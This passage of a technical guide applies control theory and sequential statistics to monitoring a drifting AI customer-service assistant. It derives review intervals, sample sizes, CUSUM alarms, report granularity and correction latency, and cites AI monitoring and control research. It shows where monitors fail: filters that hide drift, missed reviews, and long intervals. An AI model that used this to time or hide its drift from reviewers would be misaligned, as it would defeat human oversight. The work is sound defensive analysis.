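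The retailer can get the same protection by running a seventh of its test questions each day. The weekly average is then 3 points whichever day the review falls on. That average doesn't show the weekend readings of 4.8, so the reviewers also need the daily results. If the test can only run on the day of the review, irregular intervals are safer than a fixed number of weeks. Nagaraj and Lee avoid the problem by assuming a sampling interval at which no cycle goes undetected, and a retailer has to check whether its own interval meets that condition.

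### Steady drift

In case A, x rises by v = 0.2 points a day. If every review returns x to zero, the deviation just before the next review is v × T, so the longest safe interval is

T ≤ limit / v = 4 / 0.2 = 20 days.

Nagaraj also limits the interval between deep inspections of a model that updates itself to the tolerated drift divided by the drift rate. Nagaraj notes that this rule is cautious because it assumes the drift never partly cancels itself out, and that someone has to estimate or assume the rate. The formula uses distance between weights, which was a poor guide to behaviour in Nagaraj's experiment, so the retailer should calculate in points of x.

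The result is only as reliable as the assumed rate. After 20 days of observation, the 95% range for the retailer's estimated rate extended up to 0.375 points a day. At that rate, x would reach 7.5 points in a 20-day interval, so it is safer to use the 10-day interval calculated from a cap of 0.4 points per daily update.

Corrections are rarely complete. Retraining might remove only part of the deviation, and the correction fraction (c) is the share it removes. With c = 0.8, a fifth of the deviation remains after each review, and the next interval's drift adds to it. If the retailer keeps reviewing every 20 days, the deviation is 4 points at the first review, which is just acceptable. The correction leaves 0.8 points, so the deviation reaches 4.8 by the second review and 4.96 by the third, and it approaches 5 at later ones.

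To find where the peaks settle, call the eventual peak P. A correction leaves (1 − c)P and the drift adds vT before the next review, so

P = (1 − c)P + vT, which gives P = vT / c.

Keeping P at or below 4 requires T ≤ c × limit / v, which is 16 days for c = 0.8 and 10 days for c = 0.5. With c = 0.8 and a review every 16 days, the first three reviews find 3.2, 3.84 and 3.97 points, and later ones approach 4. Because the first review after approval gives the lowest reading, a team that set its interval from that reading alone would choose one that is too long.

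Partial corrections leave a standing offset. At 16 days with c = 0.8, x never falls below 0.8 points once the pattern has settled, and it averages 2.4. With complete corrections every 20 days, the peak is also 4 points, but the average is 2. Both schedules meet the same limit, but the one with partial corrections allows more breaches.

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, reaches a similar formula for a population of AI agents. Oversight pulls the agents' goals towards a target, while competition for resources pulls them elsewhere. The population settles at a distance from the target equal to the competitive pull divided by the strength of the oversight. Qian identifies this distance as the textbook error of a motor that always trails a steadily moving target. The retailer's peak has the same form, because vT/c is the drift rate divided by c/T, the share of the deviation that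 reviews remove per day.

Qian concludes that operators should first change what the environment rewards, because stronger oversight opposes the drift without removing it. That advice suits the retailer, which can halve the standing offset either by reviewing twice as often or, without extra reviews, by changing how it uses customer ratings so that v halves. Qian's own test did not support the formula. The agents' goals hardly differed in a population of frontier models, so there was no offset to measure, and Qian now presents the formula only as mathematics.

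### Random drift

Case C has no rate to divide by, so the retailer has to find the interval that keeps the chance of crossing the limit at a level it accepts.

The chance that x is above 4 points on day T is easy to calculate, since x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4√T. But x could also cross the limit on day 9 and come back by day 12. Symmetry takes care of this. Once x has reached 4, it is equally likely to be above or below 4 at any later time. So for every run that crosses the limit and ends above it, there is an equally likely run that crosses and ends below. The chance of crossing at some point is therefore twice the chance of ending above:

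chance of crossing = 2 × Φ( −4 / (0.4√T) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Nagaraj and Lee's more general formula reduces to this one when there is no steady push. For a 1% chance, the ratio 4/(0.4√T) must be 2.576, which gives T = 15 days. A retailer that looked only at the chance of ending above the limit would get 18 days. Even if it reviewed on the correct schedule, its reviewers would see only half of the excursions, because in the other half x is back under 4 points by the time they arrive.

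With a review every 15 days, there are about 24 intervals in a year. A 1% chance of crossing the limit in each one gives about a 22% chance of at least one crossing over the year. With weekly reviews, the yearly chance is below 1%. Cutting the interval from 15 days to seven reduces the yearly risk by a factor of more than 20 because a random walk rarely covers a long distance in a short time. The safe interval is also proportional to the square of the limit, so if the retailer tolerated 2 points instead of 4, it would shrink from 15 days to less than four.

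Partial corrections do little harm here because the movement left uncorrected from one interval is as likely to offset the next interval's movement as to add to it. With c = 0.8, the longest safe interval falls only from 15 days to 14.5, and with c = 0.5 it falls to about 11.

When a steady push and random movement act together, neither formula is safe by itself, because the push uses up part of the margin and leaves less distance for the random movement to cover. With v = 0.2 and a daily spread of 0.4, Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives a 59% chance that x has crossed the limit by day 20, the longest interval under the steady-drift rule. To keep the chance at 1%, the retailer has to review about every seven days.

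### Self-reinforcing drift

In case B the deviation grows at a rate of a = 0.139 a day, so over an interval of T days it is multiplied by e^(aT). A correction then multiplies it by 1 − c. Over a full cycle the deviation changes by a factor of

(1 − c) × e^(aT).

If this factor is below 1, each review finds a smaller deviation than the one before, and the loop is stable. If it is above 1, each review finds a larger deviation, even though every correction removes the share it was meant to remove. Setting the factor to 1 and solving for T gives the condition for stability:

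T < −ln(1 − c) / a.

The longest safe interval is 11.6 days for c = 0.8 and 5 days, or one doubling time, for c = 0.5. The table shows what happens if the retailer reviews every 14 days with c = 0.8.

| Review on day | Deviation found | Deviation left after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.7 | 0.35 |
| 28 | 2.4 | 0.49 |
| 42 | 3.4 | 0.68 |
| 56 | 4.7 | 0.94 |

At each of the first three reviews, the team finds the assistant within its limit and removes four-fifths of the deviation, so none of these reviews looks like a failure. The problem is visible only when the readings are compared, because each is 39% higher than the last. If the interval is too long, steady drift produces a peak that is too high but stops rising, while self-reinforcing drift produces peaks that keep rising indefinitely.

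A complete rollback avoids this condition. When c = 1, nothing carries over from one cycle to the next, so errors can't accumulate however long the interval is. But the approved assistant still has the same weakness and starts again from case B's initial deviation of 0.25 points. It reaches the limit after the escape time, (1/a) × ln(4/0.25) = 20 days, so reviews can be at most 20 days apart. For a correction that isn't a rollback, the escape time is the tighter of the two constraints only if the correction removes more than fifteen-sixteenths of the deviation, about 94%.

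The stability condition shows only that old deviations die out, but a deployed assistant keeps picking up new ones. Suppose ordinary updates add 0.05 points a day, a quarter of the push in case A, on top of the self-reinforcing growth. With c = 0.8 and a review every ten days, the loop is stable, but its peaks settle at 5.4 points. To keep them under 4, the retailer has to review about every 9.5 days. The schedule fails outright at 11.6 days, and close to that limit even a small new push produces a large lasting deviation, so the limit shouldn't serve as a target.

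The longest safe interval depends on the growth rate, which is hard to estimate early. The interval is one doubling time if each correction removes half, 2.3 doubling times if it removes 80%, and 3.3 if it removes 90%. If the doubling time turned out to be two days instead of five, the interval for an 80% correction would fall from 11.6 days to 4.6.

### Corrections that stay on between reviews

The corrections so far act once, at the review, but others keep acting until someone changes them. For example, an engineer might add policy examples to each day's training data in proportion to the deviation at the last review. Nagaraj and Lee also distinguish between these two kinds of intervention. In their model, an operator can reset the system's state, for example by restoring a snapshot, or apply a continuous throttle, such as a limit on the agent's actions.

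A standing correction has a strength K. If the last review found a deviation x₀, the correction pushes the deviation down by K × x₀ points a day and keeps pushing at that rate until the next review. Engineers call this arrangement "sample and hold". With self-reinforcing growth, the deviation at the next review is

x₀ × [ e^(aT) − (K/a)(e^(aT) − 1) ].

The loop is stable if the expression in square brackets lies between −1 and 1. It is below 1 only if K is greater than a, because a correction weaker than the growth can't stop it. It is above −1 only if

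T < (1/a) × ln( (K + a) / (K − a) ).

With a = 0.139, reviews can be up to 12.3 days apart at a correction strength of K = 0.2, 7.2 days at K = 0.3, and 4.1 days at K = 0.5. A stronger correction therefore requires more frequent review, whereas with one-off corrections a larger c allows a longer interval.

The reason is overshoot. Suppose a review finds x = 1, K is 0.3, and the next review is ten days away. The added training examples push x down by 0.3 points a day, and it reaches zero after about four and a half days. Nobody measures x then, so the correction continues for another five and a half days based on an outdated reading. By the next review x is −2.5. The breach rate can't be negative, so a negative x means the assistant has become too strict and refuses refunds the policy allows. The team then corrects in the other direction with the same K, and the following review finds x at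 6.2, well over the limit. With K = 0.2 and the same ten days, a deviation of 1 becomes −0.33 and then 0.11, and the loop settles down.

In this model, strictness grows on its own just as leniency does, which may not be true of real customers' feedback. But the overshoot doesn't depend on that assumption. If the deviation doesn't grow on its own, the condition becomes T < 2/K, and a strength of 0.3 still limits the interval to less than 6.7 days.

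Long intervals also leave less room for error in choosing K. With a review every five days, any K between 0.139 and 0.416 keeps case B stable. With ten days, the range is 0.139 to 0.231, and with twenty days it is 0.139 to 0.157. A retailer that reviewed every twenty days would have to know the growth rate to within a few per cent, and is unlikely to know it that well.

Under steady drift, a standing correction in case A settles at an offset of v/K, which is 1 point for K = 0.2 and 2 points for K = 0.1. The stronger correction halves the offset, but it also halves the longest safe interval, from 20 days to 10. Engineers usually avoid this trade-off with integral action, which increases the standing correction at every review while any deviation remains. This removes the offset if the drift is constant, but the adjustment can itself overshoot when reviews are rare.

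These formulas describe a system with one variable and a constant growth rate, and real systems can behave worse. *Robust Global Stabilizability by Means of Sampled-Data Control with Positive Sampling Rate* (Karafyllis and Kravaris, 2007) discusses systems in which the strength of the forces depends on how far the system has moved. A correction that would bring such a system back from any starting point if adjusted continuously may work only from nearby points if adjusted at intervals. The range of starting points from which the system can recover generally shrinks as the interval grows. So a schedule that has repeatedly corrected deviations of 1 point might still fail when one reaches 3.

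Karafyllis and Kravaris also give a practical reason to keep the interval well below the maximum. If a loop is stable with samples up to two seconds apart and the equipment samples once a second, the loop stays stable if one measurement is missed. For the retailer, a standing correction of K = 0.2 allows up to 12.3 days between reviews. If it plans a review every six days and one is cancelled, the gap is twelve days and the loop is still just stable.

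Review dates slip in practice, so safety depends on the longest gap that actually occurs. Wildhagen, Berberich and colleagues (2021), in *Improved stability conditions for systems under aperiodic sampling*, study loops with irregular gaps and a standing correction. They estimate the "maximum sampling interval": the loop stays stable under any pattern of reviews whose gaps never exceed it. One of their methods needs no equations for the system. It computes a guaranteed safe interval from a limited, noisy record of past deviations and corrections, plus a known bound on the noise. This would suit a retailer that has logs but no reliable growth rate. But the guarantee holds only for systems in which effects are proportional to causes, and nobody has shown that a drifting language model is one.

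### The intervals side by side

The table uses the example's numbers: a limit of 4 points, v = 0.2 points a day, a daily spread σ of 0.4 points, and a = 0.139 a day with a starting deviation x₀ of 0.25. The random-drift rows allow a 1% chance of crossing the limit in each interval. Entries marked "below" give the point where a loop becomes unstable, and the retailer should stay well short of it.

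| Drift | Correction at each review | Longest interval | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Complete | limit / v | 20 days |
| Steady | Removes a share c | c × limit / v | 16 days (c = 0.8), 10 days (c = 0.5) |
| Steady | Standing, strength K | 2 / K | Below 10 days (K = 0.2), below 6.7 days (K = 0.3) |
| Random | Complete | (limit / 2.576σ)² | 15 days |
| Random | Removes a share c | (limit / 2.576σ)² × (1 − (1 − c)²) | 14.5 days (c = 0.8), 11 days (c = 0.5) |
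| Steady and random together | Complete | From Nagaraj and Lee's crossing formula | 7 days |
| Self-reinforcing | Complete rollback | (1/a) × ln(limit / x₀) | 20 days |
| Self-reinforcing | Removes a share c | −ln(1 − c) / a | Below 11.6 days (c = 0.8), below 5 days (c = 0.5) |
| Self-reinforcing | Standing, strength K | (1/a) × ln((K + a) / (K − a)) | Below 12.3 days (K = 0.2), below 7.2 days (K = 0.3) |

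## What each review must detect and report

The intervals calculated so far assume that reviewers measure x exactly. But reviewers score only a sample of the assistant's answers, so by chance they can miss a real shift or see one that hasn't happened. Suppose they check 100 answers after the breach rate has risen from the approved 1% to 3%. About one time in five they will find one breach or none, which is what they would expect from the approved assistant.

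### How many answers one review needs

A review can go wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or it can miss a real shift. The chance of catching a real shift of a given size is called the test's power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, gives the number of answers N that a review needs to keep both errors small:

N ≥ ( ( z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) )²

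Here p₀ is the approved breach rate and p₁ is the rate the reviewers want to detect. A false-alarm rate of 1% gives z₁ = 2.326, and a power of 90% gives z₂ = 1.282. To tell a 3% breach rate from a 1% rate, the retailer needs ((2.326 × 0.0995 + 1.282 × 0.1706) / 0.02)² ≈ 507 answers.

| Breach rate to detect | Deviation x | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 points | 163 |
| 3% | 2 points | 507 |
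| 2% | 1 point | 1,689 |

Halving the shift to be detected roughly triples the required sample. A review of 163 answers takes little work, but it is reliable only once the assistant has reached its limit. The retailer therefore has to design its reviews to detect a smaller shift, such as 2 points, while there is still time to act.

These figures are a little optimistic. The formula approximates the distribution of breach counts with a normal curve, which fits poorly when breaches are rare. With 507 answers, it sets the alarm at 11 or more breaches, which gives an exact false-alarm rate of 1.5%. To compensate, NIST recommends adding 1/(p₁ − p₀) answers, which is 50 here. The formula also treats the approved 1% as exactly known. If the retailer had estimated it from a test of the same size, both tests would need about 1,270 answers. One very large test on the day of approval is therefore worthwhile,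 because it allows later tests to be smaller.

Scoring mistakes increase the number of answers a review needs. If the scorers miss a tenth of real breaches and wrongly flag 1% of compliant answers, they will measure a breach rate of 1.9% on the day of approval and 3.7% after the shift, and will need about 980 answers instead of 507. Asking the same 50 questions ten times each doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a precise rate for those 50 questions but little information about others.

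Even a review of the right size gives only a rough estimate of x. At a true breach rate of 3%, a review of 507 answers estimates x at 2 points, with a 95% range from about 0.5 to 3.5. The reviewers can be fairly sure that the assistant has moved, but they don't know whether it is close to its limit.

The reviewers also have to count breaches before any filter removes them, so the retailer should score the assistant's drafts. Suppose the retailer has a filter that blocks forbidden refunds before customers see them. If the reviewers test only what passes the filter, x could stay near zero while the assistant tries to give away more and more. Nagaraj and Lee warn that a control hides the evidence of drift when it keeps measured behaviour compliant, and they recommend monitoring what an agent attempts before any gate blocks it. In their simulation, monitors that watched attempts detected a violation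 in about 1.3 sampling intervals, however slowly the system responded. Monitors that watched the controlled outcome took longer when the system responded more slowly.

### Adding up evidence across reviews

Testing 500 or more answers at every review may cost too much. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) notes that large evaluations are expensive and poorly suited to continuous monitoring, and proposes a statistical test for changes in behaviour that needs only query access to the model. A company could therefore use the test on its own model, or a regulator could use it on a model it has certified.

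Smaller reviews can work if each one builds on the last. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, does this by keeping a running score. For the retailer, the test takes four steps.

1. Start the score at zero on the day of approval.
2. For each answer, add the logarithm of how much likelier that answer is at a 3% breach rate than at 1%. A breach adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10, and a compliant answer adds ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.02.
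3. If the score is below zero at the end of a review, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score passes a threshold, here ln(100) = 4.6.

The third step stops a run of good results from delaying detection of a later shift. At the approved breach rate, a review of 114 answers lowers the score by about 1.05 on average. Without the reset, ten such reviews would lower it to about −10.5. If the breach rate then rose to 3%, the score would take about seven more reviews to return to zero.

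The table shows an invented run of six reviews with 114 answers each, in which the shift to 3% happens after the second.

| Review | Breaches found | Change in score | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.21 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +2.15 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.09 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 3 | +1.03 | 3.09 |
| 6 | 4 | +2.15 | 5.24 |

None of these reviews would have raised an alarm alone, because a single test of 114 answers needs a threshold of five breaches to keep its false-alarm rate below 1%. The CUSUM raises an alarm at the sixth review because four slightly bad results in a row are unlikely at the approved rate.

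A rule that judged each review separately and flagged five or more breaches would catch the shift in 26% of reviews, so it would take 3.9 reviews on average, about the same as the CUSUM's 4.1. But it would raise a false alarm about once in 170 reviews, compared with about once in 700 for the CUSUM. A threshold of ln(100) guarantees an average of at least 100 reviews between false alarms, and the actual figure is often much higher. The CUSUM's advantage is larger for smaller shifts.

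Nagaraj proposes a CUSUM with two thresholds for models that update themselves. Crossing the lower threshold triggers 24 hours of shadow testing, in which the changed model runs without affecting users, and crossing the higher one requires a human to sign off. Nagaraj suggests setting the lower threshold so that false alarms occur about once every 250 business days. In a simulation on the 24-weight classifier, the CUSUM raised no false alarms in 150 honest runs of 5,000 steps each. It detected hidden drift after 7 steps when the drift was weak, and after 1 step or immediately when it was stronger.

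The CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay of any test with the same tolerance for false alarms, but this holds exactly only if its score adds up log-likelihood ratios, as the retailer's does. Nagaraj's CUSUM is only near-optimal because it adds up the KL divergence between each version of the system and the one before, minus an allowance for normal updates. Comparing neighbouring versions also means it can miss a steady drift. The retailer's CUSUM avoids this by comparing every review with the approved rate.

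The retailer's score is tuned to a sudden shift of 2 points, but the assistant drifts gradually. With 114 answers per review, the score tends to rise only when x is above about 0.8 points. If the retailer reviews every two days and the counts follow their averages, the case A alarm comes on day 12, when x is 2.4, eight days before the assistant reaches its limit. The case B alarm comes on day 18, when x is 3.0, two days before the limit. If the retailer reviews 114 answers every ten days instead, the case A alarm comes on day 20, when the assistant has already reached its limit. The day 10 review would need about 350 answers to raise the alarm.

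### How long detection takes

Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for the average detection delay, the time from when a shift is large enough to count until the reviews establish it:

delay = T × ( 1/2 + ln(1/α) / D )

The first term accounts for a shift happening, on average, halfway between two reviews. In the second term, α is the false-alarm level and D is the information one review gives about the shift, measured in nats (the unit of evidence for natural logarithms). D is the KL divergence between the shifted and approved versions, multiplied by the number of answers. Dividing the evidence required, ln(1/α), by the evidence per review, D, gives the number of reviews.

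For a shift from 1% to 3%, each answer provides 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132 nats of evidence, so a review of 114 answers provides about 1.5 nats. At a false-alarm level of 1%, the retailer needs 4.6 nats, so the delay is T × (0.5 + 4.6/1.5), or about 3.6 intervals. A retailer that reviews every two days would detect the shift in about a week. One that reviews every ten days would take 36 days, but the drift reaches the limit in 20 days in cases A and B.

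The delay depends heavily on the size of the shift. With the same 114 answers, a shift to 5% takes 1.5 intervals to detect and a shift to 2% takes 10.8. If the change does not appear in any of the test questions, D is zero and the delay is infinite.

Nagaraj and Lee point out that halving the interval halves the delay, which is true if each review stays the same size and the retailer therefore examines twice as many answers. If the retailer splits the same work into smaller reviews, it gains very little, as the first three rows of the table show.

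| Interval | Answers per review | Answers per day | Information per review | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 228 | 57 | 3.0 nats | 8.1 days |
| 2 days | 114 | 57 | 1.5 nats | 7.1 days |
| 1 day | 57 | 57 | 0.75 nats | 6.6 days |
| 1 day | 114 | 114 | 1.5 nats | 3.6 days |

At 57 answers a day, collecting 4.6 nats takes about 6.1 days however the retailer divides the answers among reviews. Reviewing more often shortens only the half-interval wait before the first review, and even that gain can disappear. At the same α, daily reviews allow twice as many false alarms a year as reviews every two days. To keep the yearly number the same, the retailer has to halve α to 0.5%, which raises the delay at 57 answers a day to 7.6 days, slightly longer than before.

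Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for a group of monitors with a fixed total number of looks. Evidence builds up at the same rate whether the monitors all look at once, take turns or look at random times, but taking turns shortens the longest gap between looks. The retailer could likewise spread its 114 answers over both days. Doing so would barely change how soon it detects a 2-point shift, but it would notice a sudden jump to a 30% breach rate sooner.

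The formula is approximate. When Nagaraj and Lee tested it in simulation, the delay grew with the alarm threshold at the predicted rate, to within about 2%, but the delays differed from the formula by about 14%. They attribute this difference to overshoot. The score moves in steps, so it usually passes the threshold by some margin, which takes extra evidence to build. The formula also assumes normally distributed readings, whereas breach counts are small whole numbers. In the retailer's case, these errors happen to cancel. The exact average is 4.1 reviews, and since the first comes half an interval after the shift, the delay is 3.6 intervals, the same as the formula gives.

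### How much a report must contain

After a review, someone has to decide how large a correction to make, often from the reviewers' report alone. For deviations that grow by themselves, as in case B, the data-rate theorem from control theory sets a minimum number of bits that the report must contain. A verdict with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit, a grade with four carries at most two, and each further doubling of the outcomes raises the maximum by one bit.

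Suppose the retailer knows x to within a range 1 point wide after one review, and the next review is ten days away. The deviation doubles twice in that time, so the range grows to 4 points. A pass/fail verdict can at best halve it to 2 points. Ten days later the range is 8 points wide, and a second verdict can at best cut it to 4. The retailer's estimate of x gets less precise from one review to the next, and its corrections can't be more accurate than that estimate. A grade with four outcomes could keep the range at 1 point after each review, and one with five or more could shrink it.

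The general rule is that each report must carry more bits than the number of doublings between reviews:

bits per review > T / doubling time

*Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (Okano and Ishii, 2018) gives the minimum number of bits per sample as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which a deviation grows between samples. In case B a deviation doubles every five days, so a pass/fail verdict, which carries one bit, is enough only if reviews are less than five days apart.

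Even then the verdict has to be the right one. The theorem assumes that the pass mark lies in the middle of the current range and moves as the range changes. A fixed pass mark at 4 points does much worse, because a growing deviation passes every review until it reaches the limit, and those passes give the retailer almost no help in sizing a correction. Nor do extra decimal places help. With 114 answers, a reading near 2 points has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a report of "x = 2.13" can hardly distinguish more than two or three levels between 0 and 4. (These bits measure how finely the report divides the possible values of x. The nats in the delay formula measure evidence for one particular shift, so the two are not interchangeable.)

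Uncertainty about the growth rate raises the requirement further. Okano and Ishii study a controller that chooses a correction at one review to cancel the deviation expected at the next. With a review every ten days, a deviation in case B grows fourfold between reviews, so the report needs more than 2 bits. If the retailer knows only that the growth factor is between 3.5 and 4.5 (a doubling time of 4.6 to 5.5 days), their formula raises the minimum to 2.5 bits. If the factor could be anywhere from 3 to 5, no amount of detail in the report is enough for this kind of controller. Reviewing every three days greatly reduces the problem, because the doubling times that give factors of 3 to 5 over ten days give factors of only 1.4 to 1.6 over three.

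The retailer doesn't need to know x to roll back to the approved version. If a rollback is the only possible response to a bad review, a pass/fail verdict is enough. The retailer needs a graded report when it plans to correct the current version and keep its improvements.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors sample pieces of AI-assisted research and grade how well the people responsible understand them. A grade below the minimum pauses work on the affected piece, and repeated failures lead to suspended releases and rollbacks. These audits assess people, but the retailer could still use grades with more levels than pass or fail and base its response on earlier results as well as the latest one.

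A report also has to identify what the reviewers tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) studies audits of models that a provider runs for its customers, and notes that nothing in an audit result shows that it has expired. It distinguishes two ways a result can expire. In version drift, the provider changes how it delivers the same model under the same name. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. If the retailer builds its assistant on such a model, reviewers can't detect either change from the name alone. The retailer's report should therefore give the dates of this review and the next, the model's exact version or a fingerprint of its outputs, the number of answers, the number of breaches and the running CUSUM score. The next reviewers need the counts to combine their evidence with the old.

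### When some reviews fail

Reviews sometimes don't happen or produce nothing usable, because the test system is down, a tired reviewer approves everything, or the report arrives after the next update. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) studies the equivalent problem for sensors that send readings over unreliable wireless links. The Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking a changing quantity, predicts the next value and then adjusts the prediction when a new reading arrives, giving more weight to more reliable readings. If readings go missing at random, the filter's average error stays bounded only when the chance that a reading arrives is above a critical value.

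For a single deviation that grows at rate a, the critical value follows from a short argument. Each interval without a reading multiplies the error by e^(aT), and so multiplies the squared error by e^(2aT). If reviews succeed with probability s, a run of missed reviews continues for another interval with probability 1 − s. The average squared error stays finite only if the growth in each interval is smaller than the rate at which such runs become rarer, which means (1 − s) × e^(2aT) < 1, or

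s > 1 − e^(−2aT).

If reviews are one doubling time apart, e^(2aT) is 4 and more than 75% of them must succeed. For daily review in case B, the minimum is 24%. The table combines this success requirement with the data-rate theorem. The third column assumes that no review fails.

| Review interval in case B | Bits needed per review | Fewest outcomes in a report | Share of reviews that must succeed |
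|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | More than 0.2 | 2 | More than 24% |
| 3 days | More than 0.6 | 2 | More than 56% |
| 5 days | More than 1 | 3 | More than 75% |
| 10 days | More than 2 | 5 | More than 94% |
| 20 days | More than 4 | 17 | More than 99.6% |

When reviews are frequent, each one can therefore be quite unreliable. A single review of 114 answers detects a 2-point shift 26% of the time. If "success" means raising a justified alarm, that rate would be barely enough for daily review and far too low for review every five days. The comparison is rough because the chance of an alarm rises as the deviation grows.

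The two requirements also interact, and *Stabilization of uncertain systems using quantized and lossy observations and uncertain control inputs* (Okano and Ishii, 2015) combines them in one formula. In case B, with reviews five days apart and no failures, a report needs more than 1 bit. If one review in five fails at random, the minimum rises to 2 bits, because the remaining reports must make up for the growth during the gaps. By the same formula, a daily pass/fail verdict with a well-placed pass mark would be enough even if almost two-thirds of the reviews failed.

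The formula also covers failures that come in clusters, as they would over a holiday or when the same tired reviewer works all week. In that case, the chance that a review succeeds after a failed one must exceed the same critical value. A schedule on which 90% of all reviews succeed could still fail this condition if one failure usually leads to another.

The critical value is harder to find for systems with several interacting deviations. Sinopoli and colleagues could give only upper and lower bounds for the general case. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, later calculated it for a broad class of systems. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, found that regular sampling can raise the critical value when a system has cycles, but that if the sampling times are slightly random, the value depends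 only on the fastest-growing deviation. Irregular review dates therefore help here, and they also protect against aliasing.

The average error and the average squared error have different critical probabilities (*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, 2009). For the average error, the argument above gives 1 − e^(−aT), which is 50% at one doubling time and 13% for daily review in case B. Between the two critical values, the average error is finite but the average squared error is not, because long runs of failed reviews contribute very large squared errors. These runs are rare, so the loop would look healthy most of the time.

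Meeting the 75% condition doesn't keep the assistant under its limit either. Suppose the retailer reviews every five days, 80% of reviews succeed, and each success rolls the assistant back to case B's starting deviation of 0.25 points. Three failures in a row leave it uncorrected for 20 days, long enough for the deviation to reach 4 points. This would happen about once every two years, or less than once a century if 95% of reviews succeeded.

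## Delay between the start of drift and a working correction

When the retailer's CUSUM raises the alarm in case A on day 12, customers are still talking to the drifted assistant. Someone has to find out what changed, then choose, build, test and release a response, and x keeps rising in the meantime.

### The links in the chain

The delay begins before any review can detect the drift. On the two-day schedule, the CUSUM barely responds until x reaches about 0.8 points, on day 4 in case A and day 8 in case B. Evidence then accumulates until the alarm.

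The correction latency L is then the total time for six steps: scoring the answers, diagnosing the cause, deciding what to do, building the correction, testing it and rolling it out. If each step takes the retailer eight hours, L is two days.

| Stage | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift too small for the reviews to register | Days 0 to 4 | Days 0 to 8 |
| Reviews gather evidence until the alarm | Days 4 to 12 | Days 8 to 18 |
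| Scoring, diagnosis, decision, building, testing, rollout | Days 12 to 14 | Days 18 to 20 |
| Deviation when the correction starts to work | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |

In case B, the correction arrives just as the assistant reaches its limit. If L were five days, x would be 3.4 points when the correction arrived in case A and 6.1 points in case B.

Eight hours per step is optimistic for some organisations. A committee that meets once a week adds an average wait of three and a half days before anyone starts building a correction. Cursor's five-hour release cycle suggests that teams that routinely build, test and roll out changes can do so quickly. The delay also depends on the type of correction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives overriding an output and halting the system as examples of intervention, and both can take effect immediately, unlike retraining a model.

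### The race against the escape time

Nagaraj and Lee's condition is that detection and reaction must together take less than the escape time. They illustrate it with a trading agent whose leverage drifts towards a limit. The leverage starts 2 units below the limit and rises by 0.1 units a second, so the escape time is 20 seconds. Monitors check the agent every 0.1 seconds, and each check yields 0.2 nats of evidence. At a false-alarm level of one in a thousand, they need 6.9 nats, or about 35 checks, so detection takes 3.5 seconds. The reaction, from the decision to act until the brake takes effect, adds another 0.05 seconds. By then the agent has used less than a fifth of its margin.

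If the monitors check every 30 seconds, the agent can reach its limit before the first check. By the same formula, the average detection delay is about 1,050 seconds, more than 50 times the escape time. With these numbers, the checks can be at most about 0.57 seconds apart.

Nagaraj and Lee call a deployment "prevention-only" when correction comes too late, meaning that its operator has to slow the drift or remove the dangerous action. That label is too strong for the trading example, where returning to faster checks would be enough. It fits better when the reaction alone takes longer than the escape time, because then no amount of monitoring helps.

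A correction that takes effect just before the escape time is not early enough, because random movement makes it more likely than not that the system has crossed its limit by then. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the correction stops the drift completely, but note that real interventions remove only part of it.

In the trading example, detection takes nearly all the time, so stopping the system faster would barely shorten the delay. An organisation that needs a week to approve a fix gains little from better monitoring, because most of its delay comes after detection.

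*Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (Kumar, 2026) measures how much of a correction's benefit is lost when it comes late. Kumar simulated a mobile network cell whose operator replaces a trusted controller with a new one just as conditions change. The simulation ran 150 new controllers of widely varying quality 20 times each and totaled the shortfall in service after the switch. The average shortfall was 47.0 with no way back to the old controller, and 20.5 with a rule that returned to it when performance fell past a threshold. Delaying the return command by five control steps raised the shortfall to 46.3, eliminating nearly all the benefit.

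A gentler method coped better with delay. It blended the two controllers' outputs and reduced the new one's share when the system seemed to be losing stability. Its shortfall was 7.6 without delay, 35.0 with a delay of five steps and 44.4 with forty. The steps have no physical duration, so these results can't be used to set a deadline for real networks, let alone for a retailer. However, they show that two corrections for the same fault can differ greatly in how much delay they tolerate.

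### How latency shortens the review interval

Under steady drift, a correction made L days after a review removes the deviation measured at the review but not the drift since then. If each correction removes all of the measured deviation, x peaks at v × (T + L), so the longest safe review interval is the escape time minus L. A two-day delay shortens that interval from 20 days to 18. The effect is similar under random drift, where the interval falls from 15 days to about 13.

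Self-reinforcing drift is worse because the deviation multiplies while the correction is on its way. Suppose a review in case B finds 1 point, and the retailer orders a correction that will remove 80% of it. Two days later the deviation is 1.32 points. The correction removes 0.8 and leaves 0.52, about two-fifths of what is there. Over a full cycle the deviation changes by a factor of

e^(aT) × (1 − c × e^(−aL)),

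provided that each correction starts to work before the next review. Keeping this factor below 1 now requires

T < −ln(1 − c × e^(−aL)) / a.

| Latency in case B, c = 0.8 | Longest stable interval |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 11.6 days |
| 1 day | 8.6 days |
| 2 days | 6.7 days |
| 3 days | 5.4 days |
| 4 days | 4.4 days |

The first two days of latency shorten the review interval by almost five days. With latency, the interval has a limit even if a correction removes all the drift the reviewers measured, because the correction does not remove the drift that builds up after the measurement. At a two-day latency, that limit is 10.2 days.

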